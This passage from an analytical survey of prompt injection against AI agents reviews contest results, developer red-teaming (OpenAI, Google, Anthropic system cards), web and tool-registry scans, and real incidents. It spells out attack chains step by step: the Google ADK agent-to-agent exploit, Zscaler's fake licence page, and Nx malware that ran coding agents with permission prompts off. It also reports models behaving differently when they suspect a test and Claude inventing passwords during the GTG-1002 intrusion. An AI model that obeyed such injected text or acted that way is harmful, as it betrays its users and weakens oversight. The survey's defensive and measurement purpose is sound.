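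The success rate per submission depends heavily on how long people persist, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. The middle column below gives this share for the hardest task with GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the average number of failed submissions before a team's first success, across all four tasks in the first phase.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success |
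|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the mail | 44% | 159 |
| A language model asked to spot injections | 32% | 506 |
| All of these together | 17% | – |

Combining defences helped far more than using the best single defence. In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. However, that phase had about a quarter as many submissions as the first and left out the two tasks that required the assistant to search for mail. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so it is unclear which change mattered.

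After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on newer models without a detector. The attacks made GPT-4o call the email tool 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47%, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign 32%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning 23%. Chen and colleagues had measured 0.2% for GPT-5 on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Unlike the templates in older benchmarks, many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages between colleagues. When the researchers put the same emails in a data file for a coding agent built on GPT-4o, 37% still worked, although the participants had written them for a different kind of agent.

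### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent can click, type and read pages while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses in this agent before outsiders did. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and it works in a loop:

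1. While reasoning about a task, the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had met that injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection. It repeats this several times before committing to a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist. It also uses them to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

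In one example, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI says the attacker can also produce harmful workflows that run for tens or even hundreds of steps.

Seeing the victim's reasoning gives the attacker an advantage over outsiders, because OpenAI doesn't show it to them. The attacker can use that reasoning to find out why an attempt failed, which is often unclear from the score alone. The simulator also lets the attacker make many attempts without touching a real account.

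OpenAI says it has already given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained in this way. Its post shows that the loop can find serious attacks and turn them into training data, but it gives no success rate for the attacker before or after the training, so it is unknown how much safer the new version is. CODEL's results offer some reason for optimism about this kind of training, but OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to handle their email however it sees fit.

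### Google's tests of Gemini

Google published numbers for a similar programme in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team attacked Gemini with malicious emails and calendar invitations written by programs. The user mentioned something private, such as a passport number, and later asked Gemini to summarise the latest email or invitation. The attack succeeded if Gemini sent the private detail to the attacker.

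The attacker didn't know the private detail or the conversation, so a single text had to work across many conversations. Each program refined its texts on practice conversations, and the researchers then tested the texts on new ones. The reported rate is the share of new conversations in which the program's best text worked. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, creating a highly successful text cost less than $10.

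Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind, together with safe responses that carried out the user's original request. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the results for passport numbers. In Actor-Critic, one model writes attacks while another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the target is to comply. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the target more likely to comply.

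| Tool | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Google describes this as an average reduction of about 47%, but the figure is in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Training almost eliminated the attacks that relied on random tokens but did much less against those in ordinary language. TAP remained nearly as effective on the calendar tool, which the training had not included.

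On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18% with Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues at Google write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security if they had relied on this test alone.

Following the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so the warning accounted for most of the protection. The warning would also interfere when a user wants the agent to share private information, such as a passport number with an airline. All these tests attacked the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

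The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had reached a similar conclusion about fixed tests in January 2025 after testing an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest new attack, developed with testers from the institute's British counterpart, succeeded in 81%. On a smaller set of attacker goals, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

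### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. With one attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table gives the card's rates for success within 15 attempts.

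| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes after Claude models had come close to a perfect score on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark. Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 suggests that 15 attempts by an attacker who studies each failure could be much more successful than 15 attempts from a collection like this.

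The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to the Opus 5 card, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests in Claude Code (its coding agent) and in computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

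Earlier cards show how much the number of attempts and the safeguards can affect how often attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan benchmark attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate at 100 would be 99%. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates of up to 92%. VentureBeat says the same three Opus figures are for coding agents, but The Decoder's account fits better with a comparison across several developers' models.

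SuperAlign, a secondary source, reports results from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 cases, so the test may have been very small. A coding agent with a limited set of tools withstood all 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. The same model's measured vulnerability can therefore vary widely with the product built around it.

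The rates for OpenAI's and Google's models in these comparisons come from Anthropic's cards, and developers don't all disclose the same things about their own models. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, an outside tester, raised the jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by continuing the attack over several turns, and that OpenAI's card has no equivalent figure. A jailbreak rate can't replace an injection rate, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still forward a passport number when injected text tells it to.

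### People and automated attackers

Tests in which people and programs attack the same target are rare. The clearest is still the one by Nasr and colleagues, in which the crowd did better than the search program. By contrast, OpenAI claims that its trained attacker found strategies against its browser agent that appeared in neither its human testing campaign against the same agent nor outside reports. This means the program added something, but OpenAI gives no counts, budgets or working hours, so we can't tell whether the program or the human testers did better overall.

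Google's researchers found their first successful attacks on Gemini by hand. They switched to automated attacks because people couldn't keep up with new versions of the model, and because its responses vary randomly, so each attack had to be tested many times. Developers have to repeat these tests with every update, so being able to rerun attacks quickly may matter more to them than whether a program can beat the best human attacker.

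LLMail-Inject allows a partial comparison between people and programs as attackers. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the participants' successful tricks into 12 families and then write 500 new emails based on them. Without any feedback or revision, 90 of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. No person attacked those two models in the contest, so the result doesn't show whether people or programs are better attackers. It shows that a program can turn people's successful tricks into new attacks at almost no cost, and anyone can download the participants' emails.

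### Prizes, self-selection and self-reporting

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, 3.2% in its 2026 contest and 0.8% in the first phase of LLMail-Inject. These rates aren't comparable because each contest defined success differently and used different models, and LLMail-Inject added defences that Gray Swan's contests lacked.

The prizes also affected what people tried. Gray Swan's 2025 rules rewarded quantity and speed, which encouraged participants to reuse a working template on as many targets as possible. This raises the success rate and can make attacks seem to transfer more widely. LLMail-Inject gave more points for harder tasks and early solutions, and did not penalise failed attempts. Teams therefore had reason to make hundreds of submissions against one difficult defence, which lowers the success rate even if they eventually succeed. Counting teams instead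 of submissions avoids this problem, but treats a team that gives up after three tries the same as one that gives up after 3,000.

Participants are self-selected, and their skill varies enormously. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of people disproportionately influenced the results. One more expert participant could noticeably raise the rate of successful attacks against the same models. Average results are also a poor guide to what a determined criminal could do, because a criminal has more to gain than a share of $40,000 and no reason to publish a good attack.

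Developers who test their own models choose the attacker, the number of attempts and which results to publish. Some also help design the shared tests. Anthropic proposed the 2026 contest, and its models did best. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models faced a similar number of people, so this is not evidence of bias. But Gray Swan gave the developers involved in the contest the attacks on their own models, to help them improve. A later model may therefore do well on similar attacks partly because its developer had seen these ones, even if the developer never trained it on the test itself.

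Comparisons are most reliable when only one thing changes. The ranking of models within the 2026 contest meets this standard reasonably well, as do the defences in LLMail-Inject's table and Google's runs with and without the warning. Comparing one developer's successive cards is riskier. VentureBeat reports a rate of 0% for Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended reasoning, while SuperAlign reports 17.8% on the first attempt for the newer Opus 4.6. Either the newer model was much worse or the test had become harder, and the rates alone don't show which.

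A newer problem for both contests and system cards is that models may behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, produced more remarks about possibly being in a test than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when an inbox looks artificial, a simulated inbox will make it seem safer than it is.

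## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Reports of attacks on AI agents "in the wild" often mix up hostile text found in public, weaknesses that researchers demonstrated, and attacks that harmed a victim. For example, the OECD's AI incident database has an entry titled *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), whose AI-generated summary says that two campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses. The security company Zscaler, which documented the campaigns, found websites built to deceive agents and showed in a sandbox that some models would pay, but it didn't identify any agent that had paid the attackers real money.

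### Hostile text on web pages

Google published the most carefully described search for such text in April 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. A program first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection.

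Much of what remained was hardly an attack. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone or add a note to their summaries, and others wanted them to recommend a business over its rivals. Many tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and some pages that told an agent to delete the user's files. It considered these crude and thought most were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Attackers were not yet making wide use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

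The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so this could be a rise from 50 pages to 66, which chance could easily explain, or from 5,000 to 6,600.

Google's scan also missed the text most relevant to the email assistant, because Common Crawl contains no private mail and skips most social media and anything behind a login. A search for stock phrases will also miss injections written as ordinary text, which GPT-5 was more likely to follow in laboratory tests, so Google's method is better at finding attacks that are less likely to work on a strong model.

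Security companies have published their own findings, usually with more alarming conclusions. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten websites that Forcepoint, which sells web filtering, found by monitoring public sites for four stock phrases. One page told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another directed them to a donation link, and a third contained a command to delete a directory. But the list also includes a page that asked for a poem about corn and another whose owner wanted his name credited and the word "cows" inserted into summaries. Sewani classifies one page as an attempt to steal an API key, a password that programs use, but it may have been a puzzle, because it also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise.

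Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. It could also mean that site owners copied a joke from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and says that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) comes from the research team of Palo Alto Networks, another company that sells defences. It describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring data and gives percentages for a larger set, but doesn't state how many pages that set contains. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output. Data destruction accounted for 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation for 9.5%. Unit 42 grades severity by the attacker's intent because it can rarely see what happened next. A single hidden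 instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent ever read it.

The most serious case was a page that advertised military-style sunglasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injected instructions to approve the page, all aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. The attacker, presumably trying to make money, hid them with methods including invisible text, several languages, and code that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in actual use.

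Adding up the companies' finds would count some sites twice. The $5,000 PayPal page is on both Forcepoint's list and Unit 42's, and a site selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's report and Zscaler's. Unit 42's article opens with a visible note telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article. A scan that counted all text addressed to AI agents as injections would wrongly include this note.

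### Zscaler's two campaigns

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* has the clearest evidence of fraud. The company, which sells defences, doesn't say how it found the sites or how many it examined, so its report can't show how common such sites are.

In the first campaign, an attacker disguised a website as the documentation for a Python library and filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when developers or their agents looked for help with the library. The attacker also placed text outside the visible area of the page, telling agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The same offer appeared in the page's structured data, machine-readable facts that websites provide for search engines and that some agents may trust more than ordinary text. Buyers could pay by card or with a small amount of cryptocurrency, and those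 who chose cryptocurrency received a fake key. Zscaler linked the page to ten code repositories that led to similar sites.

The visible page made the same offer to human developers, so a payment wouldn't show that an agent had been fooled. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

Zscaler then built its own agent with a browser and a payment tool, and tested it on the page with 26 models. The agent made the payment when running on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The money was not real, and Zscaler set no spending limit so that it could measure the greatest possible exposure. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it tried each model. The missing limit probably made little difference, since few owners would set one below $3. A rule that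 allows payments only to known recipients would have stopped the purchase whatever the amount.

The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a slightly different address. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. When Zscaler gave the models the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models was fooled. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. These are laboratory results obtained with real hostile pages, although Zscaler says they show "measurable real-world impact". They are useful because a fraudster wrote the hidden text, whereas researchers wrote most of the attacks in benchmarks.

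### Poisoned tools in public registries

Agents also read instructions that come with the tools and skills they install. Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The components came from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of agent skills and of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents).

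Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% involved prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. Of the flagged skills, 26% involved prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, 0% ran code when installed or loaded, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. Conventional malware scanners look for harmful code, so they would probably miss the skills.

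These percentages are shares of the components Ox flagged, not of everything it examined. If Ox had flagged one MCP server in 100, 22% of those would be about one in 450 of all those examined. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged or explain how Ox chose its sample.

Rates from other scans of whole collections vary widely. Island, which sells a browser for companies, found at least one sign of manipulation in about 3.3% of MCP server builds. A small developer's project, northecho-dev, scanned the source code of 1,139 MCP servers for poisoned descriptions and flagged seven, but confirmed none after checking them all by hand. Two were security tools that contained an injection phrase because they were designed to search for it. An unchecked automated count can therefore consist entirely of false positives, and Island's 3.3% includes embedded injection phrases of the same sort.

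Snyk, another security vendor, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Its software found critical security problems in 534 skills (13%), and human reviewers confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. Many of the remaining problems may be the result of careless design, but about one malicious skill in 50 is still a high rate for a marketplace from which people install software with access to their files.

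The scans also differ in what they can detect. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publishers' own computers, where outsiders can't verify which code is running. A scan of published source code, like northecho-dev's, can't detect a publisher who runs different code. Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so watching for suspicious updates would not have caught them.

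A tool can also be dangerous without being malicious. *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a white paper by the vendor Noma Security, which analysed what hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills allow an agent to do. Half of the servers that could communicate externally also handled untrusted input and sensitive data, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". The analysis shows how much damage an injection could do but gives no evidence that anyone has attempted one.

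### A public agent that could command a privileged one

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a free library for building agents, and its Python code is in a public repository on GitHub. Anyone can report a problem there by opening an issue, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. Google had set up automated jobs, called workflows, in which agents helped handle these issues and pull requests.

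In August 2026, Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, described how an outsider could get one of these agents to give orders to another. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Google accepted both of his reports and changed the repository, so the weakness doesn't rest on a vendor's word alone. The more serious attack worked as follows:

1. The outsider opens an issue containing a prompt injection. A public agent starts automatically, reads the issue and writes an analysis of it.
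2. The injection makes this agent write a command for a second agent. The workflow posts the command as a comment from the project's bot account.
3. The second agent is reserved for trusted members of the project and can change code. Before starting it, the software checks that the command came from a member's account. The bot has a member's account, so the check passes.
4. The second agent reads the same issue, and the injection makes it run the outsider's code.
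5. That code copies the passwords and keys available to the second agent and sends them to the outsider.

The check in step 3 correctly identified the account that posted the command, but it could not identify who had decided what the command would say. When only people used such accounts, the difference rarely mattered, because a member's account posted what the member had typed unless someone had stolen the password. An agent's account posts text that depends on what the agent has read, so an outsider who supplies some of that reading can use the account's authority without logging in. This is another case of David C's "confused deputy", here with a second agent that follows the deputy's commands. The email assistant would have the same weakness if its payment software accepted any order sent from the owner's address, because the assistant can also send mail from that address.

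Another rule failed in step 4. The second agent could run only commands that began with the name of Git or GitHub's command-line tool. But the rule checked only how a command began, so it didn't prevent Git from starting other programs. No rule restricted the agent's ability to write files either, so the agent could write a harmful script and have Git run it.

Three days earlier, Lisichkin had reported another attack on the same repository, in which a pull request made a public agent call a privileged reviewing agent. When he tested it on his own copy of the setup, the model did not follow his injected instruction until he presented it as a routine step under the project's contributor guidelines. The attacker could then edit members' comments and post a false approval of malicious code, but a person still had to accept the code. Google declined to pay a reward for this report because the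 attack depended on deceiving that person.

According to The Hacker News, Google deleted three workflows: the one that analysed issues, the one that fixed them, and one that analysed pull requests. The change is dated 9 June 2026, four days after Lisichkin's second report. Google wrote that the workflows had processed untrusted content with broad credentials. Pillar recommends that similar projects give each bot a separate identity with fewer permissions and use an approval signal that untrusted text can't produce. Such a signal would have stopped both attacks before they reached the second agent.

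The public record doesn't show whether the bot's stolen access token allowed changes to the main version of the code. Google told Pillar that code had to pass another internal review before it reached the codebase. The Hacker News found no sign that a criminal had used the weakness, and the ADK package that developers download was unaffected.

Lisichkin calls the discovery the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The workflows were real, but he ran at least the first attack on a copy, so this remains a demonstration. But other people were already testing the live repository. One researcher had made its public agent print a harmless marker, and Pillar gave Google a log of injection attempts by others.

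### Other demonstrations

A similar flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, required no prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the security firm Manifold Security. The agent started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was genuine. Another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. The attacker first had to get the user to install the hostile extension, which is a real obstacle, though people often install extensions.

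Secondhand accounts sometimes present demonstrations as real attacks. Help Net Security's article on Noma's white paper lists several demonstrations under attacks "seen in the wild". In one, called ForcedLeak, an attacker enters text in a company's web form, and Salesforce's agent later follows the text as an instruction and sends customer records to an outside address. In another, DockerDash, malicious text in a software package's description makes Docker's assistant run the attacker's commands. Noma's researchers discovered both weaknesses and reported them to the companies. Both products were vulnerable, but no customer is known to have lost data to either attack.

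### Attacks with victims

In most confirmed attacks, agents helped the attacker or gave the attacker a way in, and the losses came from stolen credentials or altered software.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of software build tools, on npm. When a developer installed one, a script looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the machine. It started any it found with permission prompts turned off and instructed them to search for files likely to contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where security companies counted more than 2,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets.

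The Nx attackers' malware ran with the developer's permissions, so it could instruct the agents directly and didn't need an indirect injection. Marking untrusted text would not have helped, although some agents reportedly refused the request. The attackers had gained publishing rights by exploiting an older kind of flaw, in a workflow that treated a pull request's title as part of a command. The attack was automated like ordinary malware, and no published account shows that an AI system chose the target or planned the break-in.

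The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, in February 2026 is closer to the scenario in the ADK report. Cline's developers used an agent based on Claude to sort incoming issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take control of that agent with hostile text in an issue's title, then use files shared between workflows to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Eight days after he published his findings, someone used a stolen credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line package that installed another agent, OpenClaw, without users' permission. The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline's developers withdrew it.

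Cline confirmed the unauthorised release. The claim that the attacker got the credential through prompt injection comes mainly from Khan, who says someone found his test and used it against Cline. If he is right, this is one of the few cases where an injection against an agent harmed thousands of outsiders. The harm was mild because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have installed something worse. There is no evidence that the attacker was automated.

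The hackerbot-claw campaign, also in February 2026, is the best public example of an apparently automated attacker attempting to exploit many targets. A GitHub account with that name described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Over about a week, it opened pull requests designed to exploit badly configured workflows in at least seven projects, including some run by Microsoft and Datadog. The security company StepSecurity, which traced the campaign, reported that the account ran its own code in several of the projects. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the attacker stole an access token, and the project lost published releases and had to restore its repository.

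Most of these attacks exploited ordinary workflow flaws and would have worked even if neither the attacker nor the target had used an AI agent. In one, the account replaced a project's instructions for its Claude-based code reviewer with hostile ones. The reviewer detected the attempt and refused to follow the new instructions. This is only one case, but field observations of an agent resisting an attack that a real adversary wrote for it are rare.

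The evidence for hackerbot-claw's autonomy is weaker than the evidence for the damage. The account's description is only a claim by whoever created it. The attacker's speed and variety of methods suggest a program, but a person with good scripts could have left a similar record. Nobody outside the operation has seen hackerbot-claw's instructions or knows how often its operator intervened.

Anthropic had better evidence about an operation it named GTG-1002, because the attackers used its service. In a November 2025 report, it attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The targets were the organisations' networks, not AI agents. The operators told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing and divided the work into steps that looked harmless on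 their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It doesn't explain how it measured those shares, and outsiders can't check them without the logs. The human decisions included the most important ones, such as choosing the targets and approving the move from scouting to attack. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The report is good evidence that agents can do most of the work in an intrusion, but it doesn't cover how well they attack other agents.

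An automated attacker may have no criminal behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

Hostile instructions can also reach many users without doing any known damage. In July 2025, someone used a pull request to tamper with Amazon's Q extension for programmers, adding an instruction to wipe local files and cloud resources. Amazon released the extension with the instruction in it but said an error had kept the instruction from running. Every human check before release had missed the change, and the attacker's own mistake seems to have protected the users.

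### Attacks that nobody reports

Field reports don't provide an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. Their counts of successful attacks are also unreliable. A victim has no reason to report an attack if the agent's answer hides the harm, as often happened in Gray Swan's 2026 contest. If a poisoned memory takes effect weeks later, the victim may not trace the harm to its cause.

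Some attacks are visible only to one company. Unit 42 could read the sunglasses page but could not see the decisions of the ad checkers it targeted. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's activity because the group used a commercial service that keeps records. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no records with a developer, and investigators might not be able to tell its work from a skilled person's.

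The confirmed cases come largely from software development, where issues, pull requests and workflow logs are often public. Researchers can reconstruct an attack on an open-source project from its GitHub page, but they can't examine a private inbox or a company's payment system in the same way. The lack of confirmed thefts through email assistants may mean that criminals have easier ways to steal, that they have tried and failed, or that the victims haven't noticed or haven't told anyone.

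Other biases make the problem look larger. Security vendors gain customers when a threat seems urgent, and most of them choose which findings to publish. The scans also pick up researchers' experiments. One supposed data theft that Google displayed was plainly a site owner's test, and two of the MCP servers that northecho-dev flagged were security tools.

Even the trend is uncertain. If a scan detects a share d of all attacks, then

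attacks found = actual attacks × d.

Google repeated the same method on each snapshot, which is the right way to keep d steady. But d still falls if attackers stop using stock phrases, and it rises if more pranksters copy them. Disguised attacks could therefore have increased much faster than 32%, or the 32% rise could reflect little more than a popular joke. Google expects attacks to increase because agents can now do more on an attacker's behalf and automation has made attacks easier to produce. The forecast is reasonable, but it rests more on attackers' incentives than on the pages Google found.

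## Measurements of fairness in secured systems

Laboratory tests and field reports usually give a single average rate for everyone, which can hide large differences in whom a security measure protects and whom it obstructs.

### Comparing groups

Fairness studies compare groups by the attack success rate on their tasks and by the false positive rate (the share of their harmless messages that the security measure blocks).

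The attack success rate and the false positive rate can reflect harm to different people. When an email assistant obeys an injected instruction to send money, its owner loses that money, whereas a filter that blocks an honest invoice delays payment to the plumber who sent it.

Small differences in error rates per message add up over a task. In a hypothetical example, a detector wrongly flags 1% of one group's messages and 4% of another's. An agent reads 50 messages for each task and stops if the detector flags any of them. If the errors are independent, the detector interrupts 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, of the first group's tasks and 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%, of the second's.

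In practice, a detector's errors tend to cluster. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector of AI-written text and found that its false positives were concentrated on particular websites, probably because the detector reacted to page templates. If a few senders caused most of one group's false positives, the detector would interrupt fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but those senders would rarely get a message through.

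Small samples make gaps look larger than they are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases each, the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 400 each, they differed by 4.6 points. Reliably detecting one language with an error rate 10 points above the others takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 4% takes roughly 400 messages from each group. He et al. tested their trained agents on 40 pairs of tasks in total, too few for a breakdown by group to be very informative.

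### Adversarial training on images

Concern about unequal protection goes back to image classifiers. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with the same number of pictures in each. An attacker who could change every pixel slightly always fooled a normally trained classifier. Training on attacked images helped some classes much more than others, as these error rates show.

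| Class | Normal images, before | Normal images, after | Attacked images, before | Attacked images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

The classes that were hardest to recognise gained the least protection and lost the most accuracy.

Xu and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple model where a classifier separates two classes by a single measurement. Suppose the compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the spread-out class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the attacker can shift any example by 0.5. The boundary that minimises errors without an attack misclassifies about 5% of the compact class and 12% of the spread-out class. The boundary that minimises errors under attack is closer to the spread-out class, so even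 without an attack it misclassifies less of the compact class (about 3%) and more of the spread-out class (about 15%).

The proposed remedy, Fair Robust Learning, repeatedly measures each class's error on held-out images during training. If a class's error is more than 5 points above the average, the program gives that class more weight, trains it against larger pixel changes, or does both. Doing both reduced the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, but raised the average error on normal images from 15.5% to 17.0%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the average error fell from 9.4% to 7.7%, so greater fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy. The method requires a class label for each image. A developer who wanted to even out protection between groups of people would therefore have to know who belongs to which group, which raises privacy problems.

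*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) also considers which wrong class an attacked image is assigned to, and reports a significant improvement. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

Fairness findings from image classifiers may not apply to agents, because classes such as cats and cars aren't groups of people, and changing pixels is very different from writing a hostile email. Experiments in training agents to resist injection break down their results by model, benchmark and attack, so they don't show whether the training protects speakers of some languages less than others.

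### Poisoning aimed at bias

An attacker can also make a model unfair on purpose. Ordinary poisoning tries to raise a model's error rate, whereas poisoning aimed at bias tries to make it treat groups differently. The attacker looks for poisoned examples that maximise

| error rate on group A − error rate on group B |

after the model has trained on them.

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses gradients to search for poisoning examples. The attack also worked when the attacker couldn't see the target model and developed the examples on a substitute.

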